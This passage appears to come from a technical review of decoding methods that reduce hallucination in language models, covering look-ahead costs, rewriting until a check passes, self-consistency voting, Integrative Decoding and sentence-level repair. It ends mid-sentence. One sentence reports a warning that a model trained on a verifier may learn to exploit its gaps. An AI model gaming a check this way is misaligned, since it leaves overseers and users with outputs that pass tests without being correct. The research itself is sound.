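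In biographies, an early error seems less likely to lead to more errors. Zhao and colleagues falsified a detail in the first sentence of GPT-4o's biographies, such as a date of birth, and let the model continue. The precision of the second sentence was 91.5%, compared with 92.0% after the original opening, and the precision of everything after the first sentence was slightly higher than with the original. A model that wrongly says a number isn't prime has to give a false factorisation to justify its answer, but it doesn't have to justify a wrong date of birth.

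*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) reports a stronger link between neighbouring errors. In answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one for the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters), and 1.71 times as likely for the 8-billion-parameter version. Such ratios tend to grow as errors become rarer. At 8 billion parameters, the risk was 29% after a supported claim and therefore about 50% after an unsupported one. Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.1 between neighbouring errors. With roughly 9% of GPT-4o's facts wrong, that corresponds to a risk of about 18% after an error and 8% otherwise. This ratio is larger than Chakrabarti's, but the effect on a whole biography is small. Neighbouring claims may also be wrong together because they concern the same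 obscure episode, so the falsified opening is a better test of whether one error causes another.

Commitment may also weaken the check. Chakrabarti found that semantic entropy was 28–34% lower on unsupported claims that directly followed another than on the first unsupported claim. If a detector based on disagreement missed the first error, it would give less warning about later ones.

If a system catches an error late, it may not be able to fix it well by changing only the words that follow. Huang (2026) points out in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* that once a text has named the wrong person, adjusting the later words can produce a fluent sentence about that person. The system has to go back and change the name.

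### The cost of looking ahead

Looking ahead at every step takes far more computation than checking once at the end. For an answer of 20 sentences with 25 tokens each, or 500 tokens, checking the finished text against five further samples adds 5 × 500 = 2,500 tokens.

Now suppose that the system samples five completions before each sentence. Before the first it has to generate five full answers, before the second five remainders of 19 sentences, and so on:

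$$5 \times 25 \times (20 + 19 + \cdots + 1) = 26{,}250$$

This is 10.5 times as many tokens. For an answer of *n* sentences the ratio is (*n* + 1)/2, so it grows as answers get longer. Looking ahead before every token instead of every sentence would take about 626,000 tokens.

Those figures cover only one prefix at each point, but a rule for writing has to compare several. If the system drafts four versions of each sentence and samples five completions after each version, it generates 97,000 tokens to produce a 500-token answer.

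Parallel computation reduces the delay but does not remove it. A server can generate the five samples for a finished text at the same time, so the user waits for about 500 more tokens. With look-ahead before each sentence, the system cannot start the second sentence until it has settled the first, so the waits add up to 5,250 tokens even when the five samples run in parallel. A learned score takes far less time. With their probe, Ryu and colleagues measured a total writing time 1.10 times the normal one.

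Looking ahead by only one sentence would bring the token count back to 2,500. But the samples' next sentences may cover different topics, which makes them hard to compare, and they don't show what might follow each sentence.

### Rewriting until something passes

A check on finished text examines each claim once. If a system rewrites every claim that fails and checks it again, a false claim gets many chances to pass.

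Suppose a detector passes 95% of true sentences and 10% of false ones. If 30% of 1,000 draft sentences are false, 665 true sentences and 30 false ones pass. The share of false sentences drops from 30% to about 4%.

Now suppose the model does not know the fact, so 99% of its attempts are false. Out of 1,000 attempts, on average 9.5 true sentences and 99 false ones pass the check. If the system keeps rewriting until a sentence passes, the result is false about 91% of the time.

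Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula. Let *p* be the share of attempts that are true, *τ* the probability that the check passes a true attempt, and *f* the probability that it passes a false one. Any single attempt passes with probability *s* = *pτ* + (1 − *p*)*f*. If the attempts are independent, the probability of ending with a true sentence after at most *N* attempts is

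$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{p\tau}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^N\right)$$

The fraction at the front of the formula is the share of passing sentences that are true, and it does not depend on *N*. More attempts only make it more likely that at least one sentence passes. The table applies the formula to the fact the model hasn't learned.

| Attempts allowed | Ends with a true sentence | Ends with a false sentence | Nothing passes |
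|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 89% |
| 5 | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| 10 | 6% | 62% | 32% |
| 50 | 9% | 91% | under 1% |

The check blocks nine out of ten false sentences in the first row, but by the last row the same check lets the system write something false almost every time.

The two examples can describe the same text. Suppose a model writes an answer of 100 sentences. It always gets 70 of them right and gets the other 30 wrong 99% of the time. About 30% of the first drafts are false. If the system drops the sentences that fail the check, about 4% of the remaining text is false. If it instead rewrites each failed sentence until a version passes, all 100 sentences appear and about 27 are false. Rewriting undoes nearly all the benefit of the check because most of the attempts are at sentences the model almost always gets wrong.

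Asking more judges does not necessarily help, because different judges can accept the same error. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on a set of mathematics problems were each accepted by at least six of eight language models acting as judges. A majority vote increases the share of accepted answers that are true only if it lowers the pass rate of false answers relative to that of true ones. It raised that relative rate on the mathematics problems, but not on a set of science questions.

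*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed the same ceiling in programming. The researchers accepted code that passed a short set of tests, then tested its correctness with a much longer set. Weaker models produced more false passes, and some could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. When the researchers penalized false passes, the best number of attempts was often below ten and sometimes zero. They also warn that a model trained on such a check may learn to exploit its gaps.

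### Finding something better to write

A detector only has to mark a year such as "1912" as doubtful, while a rule for writing also has to put something in its place. The model may have no better alternative. If the correct year has a probability of 0.01, it takes about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of drawing it at least once. At a probability of 0.2, 14 samples are enough.

*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) measured how often a good alternative is available when a model hallucinates. In 18 models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, between 16% and 47% of the hallucinations by instruction-tuned versions occurred even though the correct answer had a probability of at least 0.2 when the model committed to an answer. The share was higher for larger models. In most hallucinations, however, the correct answer was less probable than that. The experiment also used short answers, where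 the model commits at the first token, whereas a biography has many such points.

Even when the right answer is among the samples, the system still has to pick it. Iyengar notes that Llama 3 8B eventually produced a correct solution to 98% of a set of mathematics problems, while majority voting levelled off at about 43%. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that the model samples correct solutions to many problems only rarely, and majority voting will usually miss those solutions. Chang and colleagues' method therefore tries less probable tokens when a passage looks suspect and uses the reference model to rank the results. This can find answers that voting would miss, if the reference model has learned the fact.

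A model can also satisfy a check by saying less. "She was born in the twentieth century" is safer than "She was born in 1912", and leaving out her birth is safer still. If a model is 98% sure that she was a chemist, 90% sure of her nationality and 60% sure of her birth year, the expected precision is 98% for the first claim alone and 83% for all three, so a rule that maximised precision would make the model stop after the first claim.

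Ordinary instructions about length have the same effect on a smaller scale. Zhao and colleagues found that the precision of GPT-4o's biographies fell from 94.5% to 90.5% when they asked for about 500 words instead of about 100. If the number of claims grows in proportion to length, the longer biography contains almost five times as many true claims and between eight and nine times as many false ones. Which version is better depends on the reader, so a rule for writing has to reward true information as well as penalise errors, or it will favour short, vague answers.

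### Whether checking is easier than writing

The case for using a model to check its own text assumes that recognising a correct answer is easier than producing one. This is clearly true in some fields. For example, anyone can show that GPT-4's factorisation of 9677 was wrong by multiplying 13 by 745, without knowing the true factors. But the chemist's birth year can't be calculated. Without a source, a model asked "Was she born in 1912?" has to rely on the same training that produced the answer.

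Researchers call the difference between a model's ability to write answers and its ability to judge them the generator–validator gap. In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) measured how often a model's judgement of an answer agreed with what it had written. A model that always replied "correct" would look perfectly consistent, so they had models write both a right and a wrong answer, or shuffled the options. GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time on average, where guessing would give about 50%. On trivia questions, where it had to pick the answer it had earlier given as correct, it was consistent 95% of the time.

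That 95% is less encouraging than it sounds because it measures agreement with the model's own answer, right or wrong. A check that always agreed with the model would never reject an error. A check is useful only if it sometimes disagrees with the model and is right more often than the model when they disagree.

*RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared how likely a model was to produce each candidate answer, not just the one it would write, with how strongly it endorsed that answer when asked. For Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the correlation on a test of word categories was 0.76 overall but only 0.55 among correct answers and 0.45 among incorrect ones. When asked to complete "Olives are a kind of", the model ranked "fruit" first, yet it answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit.

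Some of this mismatch is harmless. A poodle is a dog, a mammal and an animal, so a model can fully endorse all three completions while dividing its writing probability among them. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) derives formally that as a model becomes certain which answers are correct, its judgement of each answer approaches 0 or 1, while its probability of writing a particular correct answer depends on how it chooses among the correct ones.

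Training can make the writing side and the checking side agree without making them more accurate. Rodriguez and colleagues trained the checking side to follow the writing side, which raised the correlation on word categories to 0.94 but lowered the check's AUC from 0.970 to 0.935. Training the writing side to follow the check raised the writing side's accuracy from 84% to 90%, so the check contained some information the writing side was not using. But on a word substitution test, the same training lowered the check's AUC from 0.86 to 0.72.

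The best evidence on facts comes from *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026), which trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and tested them throughout. The models could verify a fact before they could produce it. When training continued on unrelated material, they lost the ability to produce the facts much faster than the ability to verify them. A model can therefore learn a fact well enough to recognise it but not to recall it, and self-checking should help most with such facts.

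Larger models show the same gap. GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time when asked for the scores of professional basketball games from around 2013. When asked to check scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones. If those rates applied to its own answers, 87% of the answers it accepted would be right. More reasoning did not close the gap.

The 87% is probably too optimistic, because the wrong scores were supplied by the researchers rather than by the model. A model's own errors are answers it found plausible, which makes them harder to reject. In a test on weekly music charts, models were better at rejecting a random song from the top ten than one that had held the same position a week earlier or later. *UQ* (2025) adds that a model that answers hard questions better does not always judge answers better. In its tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro was better than OpenAI's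 o3 at answering but worse at judging.

The usual objection to self-checking is that writing and checking draw on the same memory. Huang makes this point about methods that have a model question its own draft, and Ryu and colleagues argue that such methods can't easily correct errors the model is confident about. Davidson and colleagues' results support a narrower version of the objection. A model's ability to recall a fact can differ from its ability to verify it when the fact is half-learned, but the model can do neither if training barely covered the fact. For example, the frontier models they tested could neither recall nor verify many of the older winning lottery numbers. For facts like these, rewriting until the text passes the model's own check gives results like those in the table above, or worse if the check is weaker than the one assumed there.

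Sharing a memory also causes problems when facts change. After Davidson and colleagues trained models on a new answer to an old question, the models wrote the new answer but still accepted the old one too. The training text never stated that the old answer was no longer true, and news reports rarely do either. Such a model could correctly write that Sadiq Khan is mayor of London but still approve a draft that names Boris Johnson.

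## Writing one answer from many drafts

A system that has sampled several answers to check one of them can also use the samples to produce a better answer. It treats them as drafts and returns either the draft that agrees best with the others or a new text that combines them. The simpler methods finish every draft before comparing them, so the system never has to score an unfinished claim.

### Voting on short answers

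The simplest method is a majority vote. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had models reason step by step towards an answer, sampled 40 solutions to each problem and counted the final answers. If solution *i* of *m* ends in the answer *a*ᵢ, the method returns

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

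where the term in the sum is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. The gain was much smaller on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, where accuracy went from 79.0% to 80.7%.

Voting helps with mathematics because many different solutions can reach the same answer. Suppose the most probable single solution has a probability of 0.05 and gives the answer 26, while ten others have a probability of 0.03 each and give 18. The total probability of 18 is then 0.30, so it will usually win a count of the final answers. When Wang, Wei and colleagues instead weighted each solution by its probability, adjusted for length, accuracy was 74.1%, about the same as with a simple count, because the model gave right and wrong solutions nearly the same weight.

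Voting brings no such gain for the chemist's birth year. If the year is a single token and the model writes it without reasoning first, greedy decoding already picks the most probable year, 1912, and a vote among many samples will pick the same one. Compared with a single random sample, a vote makes the most probable answer more likely to appear, whether or not it is right. If the right year is 1915, a single random sample gives it one time in five, but a vote among 40 samples almost never does.

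### Choosing the most typical draft

Counting works only if answers match exactly, and two biographies almost never do. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (2023) points out that majority voting is a special case of an older method, minimum Bayes risk decoding, which can handle longer texts. It needs a measure *u* of how similar two drafts are, and returns the draft with the highest average similarity to all *k* drafts:

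$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in \{r_1, \ldots, r_k\}} \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} u(y, r_j)$$

The "risk" is the expected difference between the chosen text and another answer from the same model. If *u* is 1 when two final answers are identical and 0 otherwise, an answer's average *u* is its share of the vote, as *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) derives. *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) interprets the "consensus" results of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 the same way. For longer texts, *u* can be word overlap, an entailment score or any other measure that compares two drafts. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes the winner as the most central draft.

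There is some evidence that drafts closest in meaning to the others are better. *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (2026) turned each draft into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured the distances between drafts. In mathematics, programming and summarisation, drafts near the centre were substantially more accurate than those at the edge.

Even the most central draft can contain isolated errors, though. Suppose draft A of the chemist's biography says that she was born in 1912 in Uppsala and had three children. Draft B says 1912, Lund and two children, and draft C says 1915, Uppsala and no children. A shares one of its three claims with each of the other drafts, while B and C share none, so the rule picks A. The text is coherent because the model wrote it in one go, but it includes the claim that she had three children, which neither of the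 other drafts supports.

### Asking the model to choose

In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) had the model choose the answer instead of using a similarity measure. They sampled eight answers, put them all into one prompt and asked the model to pick the most consistent one. When one question called for a list of names, no two sampled lists were the same, and the model picked the list whose names occurred most often in the others.

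On TruthfulQA, the share of truthful answers rose from 62.1% with greedy decoding to 67.7% for Google's PaLM 2-L, and from 79.8% to 82.5% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The answers stayed about as informative or became more so, so the model was not just choosing evasive ones.

The method depends on how well the model processes a long prompt. Accuracy on GSM8K fell when the number of drafts rose from eight to 16, and summaries of television episodes stopped improving after five drafts. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model has difficulty processing the longer prompt and counts imperfectly. Cheng and colleagues later found that the method tends to return whichever draft comes first, and that adding drafts often worsened the results of weaker models such as Llama 2 7B.

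Chen and colleagues had shuffled the drafts five times to test whether their order mattered, and PaLM 2-L's scores hardly changed. But a model that always returned the first draft would also pass that test, since the first draft after shuffling is a random one. PaLM 2-L's choices scored clearly higher than random choices from the same drafts, which is better evidence that it wasn't choosing by position alone.

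Comparing drafts two at a time avoids putting them all in one long prompt. In *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2024), a separate judge model scored how similar each pair of drafts was, and the method picked the draft with the highest average score. This raised the win rate of Llama 3.1 models on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, by 4.85 percentage points on average over greedy decoding. Universal Self-Consistency gave a smaller gain. AlpacaEval measures which answer a judge prefers, so a higher win rate is only weak evidence of fewer factual errors.

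### Choosing one sentence at a time

A system can also make the choice repeatedly while it writes. Malon and Zhu (2024), in *Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses*, sample five versions of the next sentence and discard any without a subject and a verb. They add the best of the rest to the answer, then sample five versions of the sentence after that. The score of a sentence with *m* words is the average number of sampled sentences that contain each word:

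$$\text{score}(s_i) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \sum_{k=1}^{5} \mathbf{1}[w_j \in s_k]$$

If all five sentences read "She was born in" followed by a year, and three of them give 1912, a sentence with 1912 scores (5 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 3)/5 = 4.6. A sentence with a year that no other version contains scores 4.2. If the five sentences were about different things, a sentence's score would partly measure how common its topic is.

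Malon and Zhu tested the method on summaries of news articles, where the article limits what can come next. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, Llama 2 13B's score on an automatic test of faithfulness rose from 0.447 with greedy decoding to 0.619 with their method. When they instead sampled five complete summaries and chose among their sentences, without rewriting later sentences to follow from the earlier choices, the score was 0.510. Most of the gain therefore came from letting each new sentence continue the text already chosen.

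The method's advantage was smaller or absent on other measures. Human annotators found no error in 74.7% of its sentences, compared with 69.0% for beam search. On a second set of articles, from the BBC, the figures were 74.1% and 73.9%. With Mistral 7B, beam search scored much better on a different automatic test, which checks answers to questions about the summary against the article. All of these tests measure faithfulness, and Malon and Zhu call for tests on tasks other than summarisation.

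### Merging the parts that agree

A system has to combine drafts to remove draft A's claim about three children and keep the rest. *Integrate the Essence and Eliminate the Dross* (2024) introduced fine-grained self-consistency, in which the model finds the segments that the drafts share and writes a new answer from them.

Cheng and colleagues tested this on LongFact with Llama 3 8B, alongside two versions of self-endorsement. Self-endorsement splits each draft into claims and scores every claim by how well it agrees with the other drafts. One version returns the draft with the best score, and the other writes a new answer from high-scoring claims.

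| Method | Drafts | Precision | Recall@128 | F1@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | none | 90.0 | 70.7 | 78.8 |
| Universal Self-Consistency | 4 | 89.7 | 71.8 | 79.3 |
| Self-endorsement, choosing a draft | 10 | 92.5 | 68.0 | 77.7 |
| Self-endorsement, writing a new answer | 10 | 91.8 | 47.7 | 62.0 |
| Fine-grained self-consistency | 5 | 92.5 | 47.3 | 60.2 |

Fine-grained merging raised precision by 2.5 percentage points but cut recall by 23.4. A typical answer went from about 90 true claims and 10 false ones to about 61 true and 5 false, so the method removed roughly six true claims for every false one. Recall also fell by 3 to 24 points for the other five models tested.

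The two versions of self-endorsement score claims in the same way, but choosing a complete draft lowered recall by less than 3 points, while writing a new answer lowered it by 23. Much of the content therefore seems to be lost when the model rewrites. A test of agreement also rejects true claims that appear in only one or two drafts, and long answers contain many such claims because each draft includes somewhat different material.

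### Integrative Decoding

Cheng and colleagues' own method, Integrative Decoding, builds the comparison into the choice of each token. It starts from an objective for the whole answer. A good answer *y* to a prompt *x* should agree with the drafts, and it should also be a natural reply to the prompt. If *s*(*y*, *r*ⱼ) is the average probability that draft *r*ⱼ supports the claims in *y*, and *α* is a constant weight, the aim is to find the *y* that maximises

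$$H(y) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \big[\, s(y, r_j) + \alpha \log P(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

No system can compute this for every possible answer, and *s* has no value for an unfinished claim. Cheng and colleagues get round this with an assumption. They show the model the question, one of the drafts and the question again, with an instruction to answer it once more. A model in this position tends to write text that is consistent with the draft and that also answers the question. They therefore assume that the log-probability of an answer after seeing the draft is proportional to the term in brackets:

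$$\log P(y \mid x, r_j, x) \;\propto\; s(y, r_j) + \alpha \log P(y \mid x)$$

The left side is something a language model computes one token at a time. Adding it up over the drafts, and taking the best token at each step instead of searching over whole answers, gives the rule for writing:

$$\hat{y}_t = \arg\max_{v} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \log P(v \mid x, r_j, x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

The system samples *k* drafts and builds *k* prompts, each containing a different draft. It runs the model on all the prompts at once, adds up the log-probabilities for each candidate token across them, and picks the token with the highest total. It then appends that token to all *k* prompts and repeats, so every prompt continues the same answer.

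Suppose three drafts give the chemist's birth year as 1912, 1912 and 1915, and the new answer has reached "She was born in". With the first draft in the prompt, the model gives 1912 a probability of 0.6 and 1915 a probability of 0.3. With the second draft the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.4, and with the third they are 0.1 and 0.8. The sums are

$$\text{1912:} \quad \ln 0.6 + \ln 0.5 + \ln 0.1 \approx -3.51$$

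$$\text{1915:} \quad \ln 0.3 + \ln 0.4 + \ln 0.8 \approx -2.34$$

The system writes 1915, although two of the three drafts have 1912 and a vote would have chosen 1912. Averaging the probabilities would also give 1915 here, by 0.50 to 0.40, because the third prompt favours 1915 more strongly than the other two favour 1912.

The two rules can give different results when one prompt gives a token almost no probability. Adding logarithms ranks tokens in the same order as multiplying the probabilities, so a single very low value can give a token a low rank even if its probability is high under the other prompts. In the next example, the third draft has 1921.

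| Year | Prompt with draft 1 (1912) | Prompt with draft 2 (1912) | Prompt with draft 3 (1921) | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1912 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.003 |
| 1915 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.036 |
| 1921 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.007 |

Averaging gives 1912, but multiplying gives 1915 because no prompt rules it out, even though it isn't in any of the drafts. The product rule therefore acts partly as a veto. The support score in the original objective doesn't have this effect, because it lies between 0 and 1, so one draft out of three can lower the average by at most a third. A log-probability has no lower limit, so one draft can lower an answer's score by any amount. To that extent, the assumption behind the method changes what it maximises.

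Whether a veto helps depends on how often the draft that disagrees with the others is right. Wang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Think in Parallel, Answer as One*, compared the two rules on competition mathematics, with different chains of reasoning in the prompts instead of different drafts. Averaging the model's raw scores, which ranks tokens in the same order as adding log-probabilities, beat averaging the probabilities by 2 to 13 percentage points in all nine combinations of model and number of chains. A veto may suit mathematics better than biography, because a chain of reasoning that rules out an answer may have found a contradiction, while a draft with a different birth year may just be a different guess.

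### Its first results and later ones

In Cheng and colleagues' tests, Integrative Decoding did better than the other multi-draft methods on most measures. With Llama 3 8B, it raised the combined score for truth and informativeness on TruthfulQA from 51.6 to 62.8. It also raised the share of correct statements from 26.6% to 42.0% on a test where the model lists five achievements of a computer scientist, and raised F1 on LongFact from 78.8 to 83.6.

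On LongFact, the method improved both recall, from 70.7 to 77.7, and precision, from 90.0 to 92.2. A typical answer gained about nine true claims and lost one or two false ones, so the higher precision did not come from making fewer claims. Scores on the achievements test also kept rising up to 16 drafts, the most the researchers tried, whereas scores for Universal Self-Consistency often levelled off or declined. Each prompt includes only one draft, so using more drafts doesn't make the prompts longer.

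Several details weaken these results. On LongFact, Integrative Decoding used 16 drafts and the methods in the table above used between 4 and 10, partly because some of them have to fit all the drafts into one prompt. GPT-4 judged the LongFact claims without a source to consult, so an error it shared with the writing model would have counted as true. When three students judged 128 TruthfulQA answers by hand, they accepted 84 from Integrative Decoding and 82 from a simpler method that asks the model to reflect on all the drafts and write a new answer. The gains also varied between models, with Llama 2 7B improving by only 1.1 points on the achievements test.

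Vague statements may account for part of the improvement on that test. In an example from Cheng and colleagues about David Parnas, a pioneer of software engineering, the greedy decoding answer included two specific techniques that were wrongly credited to him. The Integrative Decoding answer was limited to themes that recurred in the drafts, such as information hiding and modular programming, and all five of its statements passed. But one of them was only that he was instrumental in advancing the theory of software architecture, which would be hard to mark as wrong.

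The method's effect on coherence is uncertain. In a comparison using GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the language of the method's TruthfulQA answers was rated no different from that of greedy decoding in 73–83% of cases, and the rest were split fairly evenly between the two. But those answers are about a sentence long, and switching between drafts should cause more trouble in longer texts. Chang and colleagues say that the output often lacks coherence and depends on the sampling temperature. Cheng and colleagues had found improvements at every temperature they tried, from 0.3 to 0.7.

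In 2025, Chang and colleagues tested Integrative Decoding as a baseline for their own method, Monitoring Decoding, and got much weaker results. The table shows the change from greedy decoding to Integrative Decoding. The TruthfulQA figures combine truth and informativeness, and the others are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 37.9 → 38.0 | 42.4 → 40.9 | 43.6 → 36.5 |
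| TriviaQA | 64.8 → 59.3 | 72.4 → 77.0 | 54.0 → 41.7 |
| NQ-Open | 36.6 → 33.1 | 39.6 → 38.5 | 23.0 → 19.0 |
| GSM8K | 24.2 → 10.9 | 81.4 → 73.1 | 60.9 → 48.3 |

Scores fell in ten of the twelve comparisons. The same Llama 3 model gained 11.2 points on TruthfulQA in one paper and lost 1.5 in the other. The set-ups clearly differed, since greedy decoding alone scored 51.6 in the first and 42.4 in the second. Cheng and colleagues also used a separate set of questions to choose the number of drafts for TruthfulQA, and researchers usually put more effort into tuning their own method than competing ones. The two papers don't show how much the method would help on a new task.

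The losses on GSM8K may occur because two correct solutions can take steps in a different order, so a token that fits one at a given point may not fit the other. Adding token probabilities across the two can then produce a solution that follows neither. Chang and colleagues' other results partly support this explanation. With Llama 3, fine-grained merging, which combines the drafts by rewriting, lost only 0.5 points on GSM8K. But Universal Self-Consistency, which returns a complete draft, lost 7.5 points, so mixing solutions cannot be the only problem.

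If all the drafts contain the same error, every prompt favours that error. This limit applies to every use of agreement, and it is the most important one for factual text.

### What the drafts cost

Writing a 500-token answer from four drafts takes 2,000 token predictions for the drafts and another 2,000 for the final text, because the model runs on all four prompts at every step. That is eight times as many predictions as writing the answer once, and with 16 drafts it is 32 times as many. This multiple stays about the same for longer answers, but it would grow with length if the model looked ahead to the end of the answer before every sentence instead.

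Two teams measured the delay per token of the final answer, relative to greedy decoding.

| Method | Four drafts, Llama 3 8B on TruthfulQA | Eight drafts, Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Self-Consistency | 9.1 | 12.3 |
| Integrative Decoding | 11.0 | 9.2 |
| Fine-grained self-consistency | 19.3 | 15.9 |
| Self-endorsement | 71–82 | not tested |

The left column comes from Cheng and colleagues, who processed 64 questions at a time, and the right one from Chang and colleagues, who processed one at a time. The 9.2 is about what one would expect from writing eight drafts one after another and then the answer. A service that wrote all the drafts in parallel would have a shorter delay but need the same amount of computation.

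Some of that computation is repeated. Several answers to "What is the capital of Brazil?" may all begin "The capital of Brazil is", and a standard system recomputes the probabilities for those words each time. In *Decoding Memories* (2025), Gao, Liu and colleagues found that more than 70% of pairs of sampled answers from Llama 2 7B began with the same words. Their Decoding Memory Pipeline stores the model's scores for each finished sample. As long as a new sample matches the beginning of an old one, the system looks up the scores instead of running the model. Looking up the scores doesn't change the probabilities of the samples.

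The pipeline saves more computation by making some tokens less random. It repeats a stored token if the model gave it a probability above 0.8, and it lowers the temperature for words that seem to add little to the question. On four sets of questions, the full pipeline was 1.9 to 2.8 times as fast as normal sampling, while the average AUC of seven detectors fell by at most half a percentage point. On TriviaQA, looking up scores alone avoided 57% of the model's work, and the full pipeline avoided 67%.

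Gao and colleagues tested the pipeline only for detecting hallucinations, mostly in short answers. It needs extra memory, and long drafts soon diverge, which leaves less to reuse. In Integrative Decoding, the pipeline could speed up only the drafting, because the final prompts contain different drafts. Halving the computation for the drafts would cut the total by about a quarter.

Another option is to vary the number of drafts. *A Self Consistency Based Reranking for Narrative Question Answering* (2026) describes versions of voting that stop early to save computation while maintaining performance. For example, a system could stop after three samples if they all agree and otherwise go on to ten. For a question where the model gives one answer a probability of 0.95, this takes four samples on average. For the chemist's birth year, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, it takes 8.4. A drawback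 for factual questions is that the system also stops early when the model confidently repeats an error. Early stopping is also harder to apply to a biography, because the drafts may agree on the profession and disagree on the year.

### Keeping the reasoning separate

Newer methods combine drafts only after the model has finished reasoning. In ThinkMerge, a method from Wang, Du and colleagues, the model writes several independent chains of reasoning. It then writes one answer, and at each token the system averages the raw scores from all the chains. The chains can work in different orders without disturbing one another, which avoids the likely cause of some of Integrative Decoding's losses on GSM8K. To shorten the wait, the system can start the answer as soon as enough chains are ready. On competition mathematics, this changed accuracy by less than a percentage point when the system merged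 eight chains.

Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, give a mathematical reason for multiplying probabilities across chains. Let *m*(*a*) be the total probability that the model gives answer *a*, added up over all the ways it might reason. If *z*₁ to *z*ₖ are independent chains of reasoning, then

$$m(a)^k = \mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{i=1}^{k} P(a \mid x, z_i)\right]$$

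so the product, averaged over many groups of *k* chains, equals the answer's total probability raised to the power *k*. Raising probabilities to a power makes the leading answer more dominant, as lowering the temperature does for a single token. For the chemist's birth year, a large *k* gives almost all the probability to 1912. The method is therefore a gradual form of majority voting that also works when no two answers match.

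The equation holds for complete answers, and Arzhantsev and colleagues approximate it token by token. With 32 chains from Qwen3-8B, their method solved 34.3% of a set of recent programming problems, compared with 29.6% for a single sample and 30.9% for majority voting. On mathematics, where answers are easy to count, majority voting did slightly better, with 93.2% compared with 92.4% for their method. The researchers did not test factual prose.

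The closest evidence on facts comes from Wang, Du and colleagues, who merged the work of AI agents that search the web for hard-to-find information. On one set of research questions, merging eight searches raised the score of the largest agent, which has 32 billion parameters, from 50.4% to 57.6%. An agent with 3 billion parameters gained slightly from merging two searches, but merging eight cut its score on the same questions from 26.4% to 5.4%. Wang, Du and colleagues say the score fell because the small agent's many poor searches outweighed its few good ones.

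## Stopping to check and rewrite during the answer

Writing several complete drafts uses much of the extra computation on text that was never in doubt. A system can instead write a single answer, stopping at intervals to test the newest part. If that part fails, the system repairs or replaces it before continuing, so that the rest of the answer does not build on the mistake.

### How much to write before checking

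The system can stop to check its text after a few tokens, after each sentence or at the end of a complete draft. Stopping after a few tokens means little text has to be discarded when something is wrong, but those tokens often don't contain a claim to test yet. A sentence usually contains at least one complete claim, and the model can still correct it before writing the next one. Checking a complete draft can also reveal contradictions between distant sentences, but by then an early error may have affected everything after it. Some methods check at more than one of these scales, such as *Token-Guard* (2026), which tests individual tokens at each reasoning step and then scores longer fragments.

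False alarms matter more when a system checks longer units of text. Suppose a check wrongly flags 5% of true claims, independently of one another, and each sentence contains four claims. It will then flag at least one claim in 19% (1 − 0.95⁴) of entirely true sentences and in 98% of entirely true drafts of 20 such sentences. A system that discarded every unit with a flagged claim would almost never accept a long draft, so methods that check whole drafts edit them instead.

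### Repairing each sentence

Varshney, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, limited checks to details that the model seemed unsure of. Their system finds low-probability details in each new sentence, checks them, corrects the ones that fail and continues from the corrected text. In the chemist's biography, it might check a birth year with a probability of 0.6 and skip a birthplace with a probability of 0.97. This saves work, but the system doesn't check the confident errors that tuned models make.

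*Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (2023), by Mündler and colleagues, treats self-contradiction as a warning sign of hallucination. After the model writes a sentence, the system asks it for another at the same position in the text, using a prompt likely to produce a conflict with the first. A model then judges whether the two sentences contradict each other. If they do, the system revises the text to remove the conflict. According to the review *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024), detection reached an F1 of about 80%, and the method removed up to 89.5% of the self-contradictions in ChatGPT's text. Results depended heavily on which model was the judge. GPT-4 and ChatGPT did well, while the open models Vicuna-13B and Llama 2 70B removed few contradictions.

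If two sentences contradict each other, at least one is false, but the contradiction doesn't show which. Deleting the disputed detail is therefore safer than choosing a version. If the model repeats an error in both sentences, the error stays in the text because it creates no contradiction.

Kang, Ni and Yao (2023), in *EVER*, check every factual detail of a sentence, however confident the model is. Their system works as follows:

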